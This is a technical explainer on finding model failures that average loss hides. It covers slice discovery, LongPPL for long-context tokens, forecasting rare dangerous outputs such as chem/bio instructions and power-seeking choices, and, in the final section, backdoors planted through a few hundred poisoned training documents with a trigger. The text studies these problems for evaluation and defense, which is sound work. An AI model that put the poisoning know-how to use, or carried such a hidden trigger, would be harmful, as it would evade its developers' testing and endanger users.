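Slice discovery methods look instead for groups of similar examples with a high average loss. The Spotlight method uses the network's last hidden layer, where each example is a point and similar examples tend to be close together. It gives example $i$, at position $x_i$, the weight

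$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0\right),$$

then searches for the centre $\mu$ and the setting $\tau$ that give the highest weighted average loss. A larger $\tau$ makes the region smaller. The weights must add up to at least some minimum, usually 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, since otherwise the search would settle on a few outliers.

On the Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. For a model that predicts the perceived gender of a face, the regions included faces in profile, young children and Black faces in poor lighting. The results were less clear for a question-answering dataset and chest X-rays.

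*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents each example with an embedding from a separate model, such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It groups examples that are close together and have similar labels and predictions into slices, so one slice might consist mostly of false alarms on pictures of a certain kind. It then offers the phrase closest to each slice as a description.

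### How often slice discovery works

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice on which the model did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually went with the label, and some had many wrong labels. Domino accurately identified 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

Domino therefore missed almost two-thirds of the known failures. The 36% also doesn't measure how many of the slices Domino reports are real failures, because the test counts only the reported slice that best matches the known one. The others could be real failures that nobody had labelled, or noise.

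Even the best-matching slice often includes images from outside the true slice. In tests with simulated models on natural images, on average 57% of the ten images that fitted the best-matching slice most closely belonged to the true slice, compared with 76.5% for chest X-rays.

These methods also depend on the representation they search. For trained image classifiers, using the classifier's own last layer instead of CLIP reduced this score by nearly 15 percentage points. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this happens because training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how an X-ray was taken. If the network's last layer doesn't represent a difference, clustering that layer's outputs can't reveal it, even if the difference causes errors.

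Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results when they used ordinary clustering to look for subgroups with more errors. They compared a cluster with many errors and a cluster with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, which would have been a strong clue that errors were related to drains. For X-rays of bones and joints, the shares with metal implants were 29% and 26%, so the clusters gave little sign that the network was much better at detecting implants than other abnormalities.

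### Confirming a slice on fresh data

Anyone who searches enough slices will find one that looks bad. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of input, and a developer checks 1,000 slices of 100 examples each. The worst slice will probably have an accuracy of about 80% by chance. Spotlight will also report a bad region whether or not there is one. If $\tau$ is zero, every example can have a weight of 1, which makes the weighted average equal to the ordinary average, so the highest weighted average the search can find is never below the ordinary one.

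As with flips, the remedy is to choose the slice on one set of data and measure it on another. This works only if the slice has a definition that applies to new examples, such as "reviews in Spanish" or a region with a fixed centre and width. Eyuboglu and colleagues, for example, defined slices on validation data and scored them on test data.

Fresh examples of a rare slice can be hard to get. An accuracy of 80% on 400 of them would be almost seven standard errors below 90%, which is convincing evidence of a real difference. But if the slice makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample would need 80,000 examples to include that many. It may be easier to collect them deliberately, for instance by looking for more reviews in Spanish.

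Shuffling the subclass labels gives a rough idea of how much accuracy would vary between subclasses by chance. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues randomly reassigned these labels within each of the 20 groups in CIFAR-100, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by an average of 66%, so about a third of the original variance could have been due to chance.

New data can confirm that a model does poorly on a subgroup without showing why. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studied networks that classify regions of mammograms. Traits such as race, age and breast density are related, so a gap between two races could come from a difference in breast density. After allowing for this, the study found no significant association between race or density and missed abnormalities, but architectural distortion, a subtle change in the tissue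 pattern, still made a miss more likely.

### Tokens that depend on distant context

In long documents, the failure may be in only a few tokens. Suppose a report gives the cost of a bridge on page 1 and repeats it on page 60. To predict the figure on page 60, a model has to use text from 59 pages earlier. It can predict most of the other words from the few sentences before them.

Average token loss is a poor measure of whether a model can use distant text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, had about the same perplexity as models designed for much longer texts.

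Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, showed the problem using a test in which a model has to retrieve a number from a particular line of a long prompt. Most of the answer is a stock phrase that any model can complete, and only the number depends on the earlier text. As the prompt length varied, accuracy on the test correlated strongly with perplexity on the number but had almost no correlation with perplexity on the other tokens.

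Ordinary text doesn't come with the important tokens marked, so their method, LongPPL, has to find them. A reference model that is good with long texts predicts every token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part. A token counts as a key token if it passes two tests:

$$\ell_{\text{short}} - \ell_{\text{full}} > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{full}} < 2.$$

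The first means the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. Here are three made-up tokens from the bridge report.

| Token | Loss with recent text only | Loss with full text | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in "the cost of" | 0.1 | 0.1 | No, the distant text doesn't help |
| The cost, repeated from page 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
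| An engineer's unusual surname | 11.0 | 7.5 | No, it is still hard to predict |

LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only. On the retrieval test, where the answer tokens are known, the two conditions together separated them from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the first condition alone.

Fang and colleagues then calculated several models' LongPPL on GovReport, a collection of long government reports, and compared it with their scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. The correlation was −0.96, so models with lower LongPPL tended to score higher. Ordinary perplexity on the same reports was almost uncorrelated with the scores. But a correlation across different models doesn't show that LongPPL would detect a small loss of ability between two versions of the same model.

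### Later uses of LongPPL

In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), key tokens made up 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 GovReport documents, with the recent text set at 4,096 tokens. If a model lost the ability to use distant text and its loss on these tokens rose from 0.5 to 3.5 nats, the average loss would rise by only 0.043 nats. An improvement of 0.05 nats on all the other tokens would more than offset this increase.

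The rarity of key tokens also makes LongPPL noisy. The number per document ranged from 6 to 7,127. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that estimates from documents with fewer than ten key tokens were occasionally extremely large, and excludes those documents. A single token could cause this. In a document with five key tokens, a loss of 20 on one of them adds 4 to the average loss and multiplies the perplexity by about 55.

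Pooling tokens from all documents before averaging avoids these spikes, but gives more weight to documents with many key tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) pooled 3,920 key tokens from 49 documents. A fiftieth document had no key tokens, so it didn't affect the average.

LongPPL isn't always a better measure. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out the reasoning for a problem, all in fairly short texts. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82. This makes sense, because LongPPL discards most of the tokens, which loses information when little depends on distant text.

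Some researchers question whether averaging is the whole problem. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the test texts may contain too few long-range connections. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) agrees with Fang and colleagues that averaging can hide confident mistakes, but argues that perplexity itself also tends to favor less confident models, a bias that choosing better tokens wouldn't fix.

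LongPPL also depends on the reference model. If the reference model can't connect two distant passages, the tokens that depend on that connection won't become key tokens, and predicting them won't improve a better model's score.

### One failure in a million queries

Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test is unlikely to include even one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding no dangerous answers. Over a billion queries, the model would give 1,000 of them on average.

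A test that finds no failures can't rule out rare ones. If a developer sees no failures in 10,000 queries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion queries. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, the developer would have to test about three million queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces the bad output, which they call its elicitation probability. If a developer samples only one answer per query, a query with a probability of 1% and one with a probability of 0.000001% will both usually look safe, even though the first is a million times more likely to produce the bad output.

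If the bad output is one particular text, the developer can calculate its probability directly from the token losses, as in the book experiments. Otherwise, the developer has to sample many answers to the same query and count the bad ones, which takes much more compute.

For $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one bad output from sampling each query once is

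$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

This can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. With 100,000 queries at a probability of 0.001% each, it is 63%.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A large deployment will probably include worse queries than any in the test. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

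which rises with $p$. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that under certain conditions these points should lie close to a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000.

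On this line, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is 2 and the test has 1,000 queries, so the last three rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ for the worst query | Probability of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
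| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

The worst query in the test almost never produces the bad output, but the worst of a million queries would produce it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They also extrapolated from average behavior by fitting a normal curve to all the scores in the test. This underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

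The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, partly because its line depends on only ten queries and can change a lot with a different random test set.

The method did better when the probabilities were larger. In another experiment, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 sets of instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant. They then gave a model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power. The method's forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad action was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. But answers to multiple-choice questions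 may not reflect what the model would do in more open-ended situations.

These experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and the result is hard to check. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as in the test, but people who want dangerous answers will change their queries until one works.

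### Failures that need a trigger

That assumption fails completely for a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone can plant a backdoor by adding documents to the training data that pair the trigger with the behavior. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally. A test set of ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the average loss can't show the failure, however large the test set is.

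Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, and a few hundred can be enough. Three hundred poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up one token in 20,000 of the smallest training set and about one in 870,000 of the largest. As the dataset grows, the poisoned text therefore has less effect on the average training loss, even though the attack needs no more documents.

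Forecasting from elicitation probabilities is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model's behavior without the trigger may be unrelated to its behavior with it. A developer could instead search for inputs that produce the bad behavior. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can miss real failures by looking in the wrong place, and can also find inputs too unusual for any user to send. However, an attacker who planted a backdoor may plan to send an unusual input.
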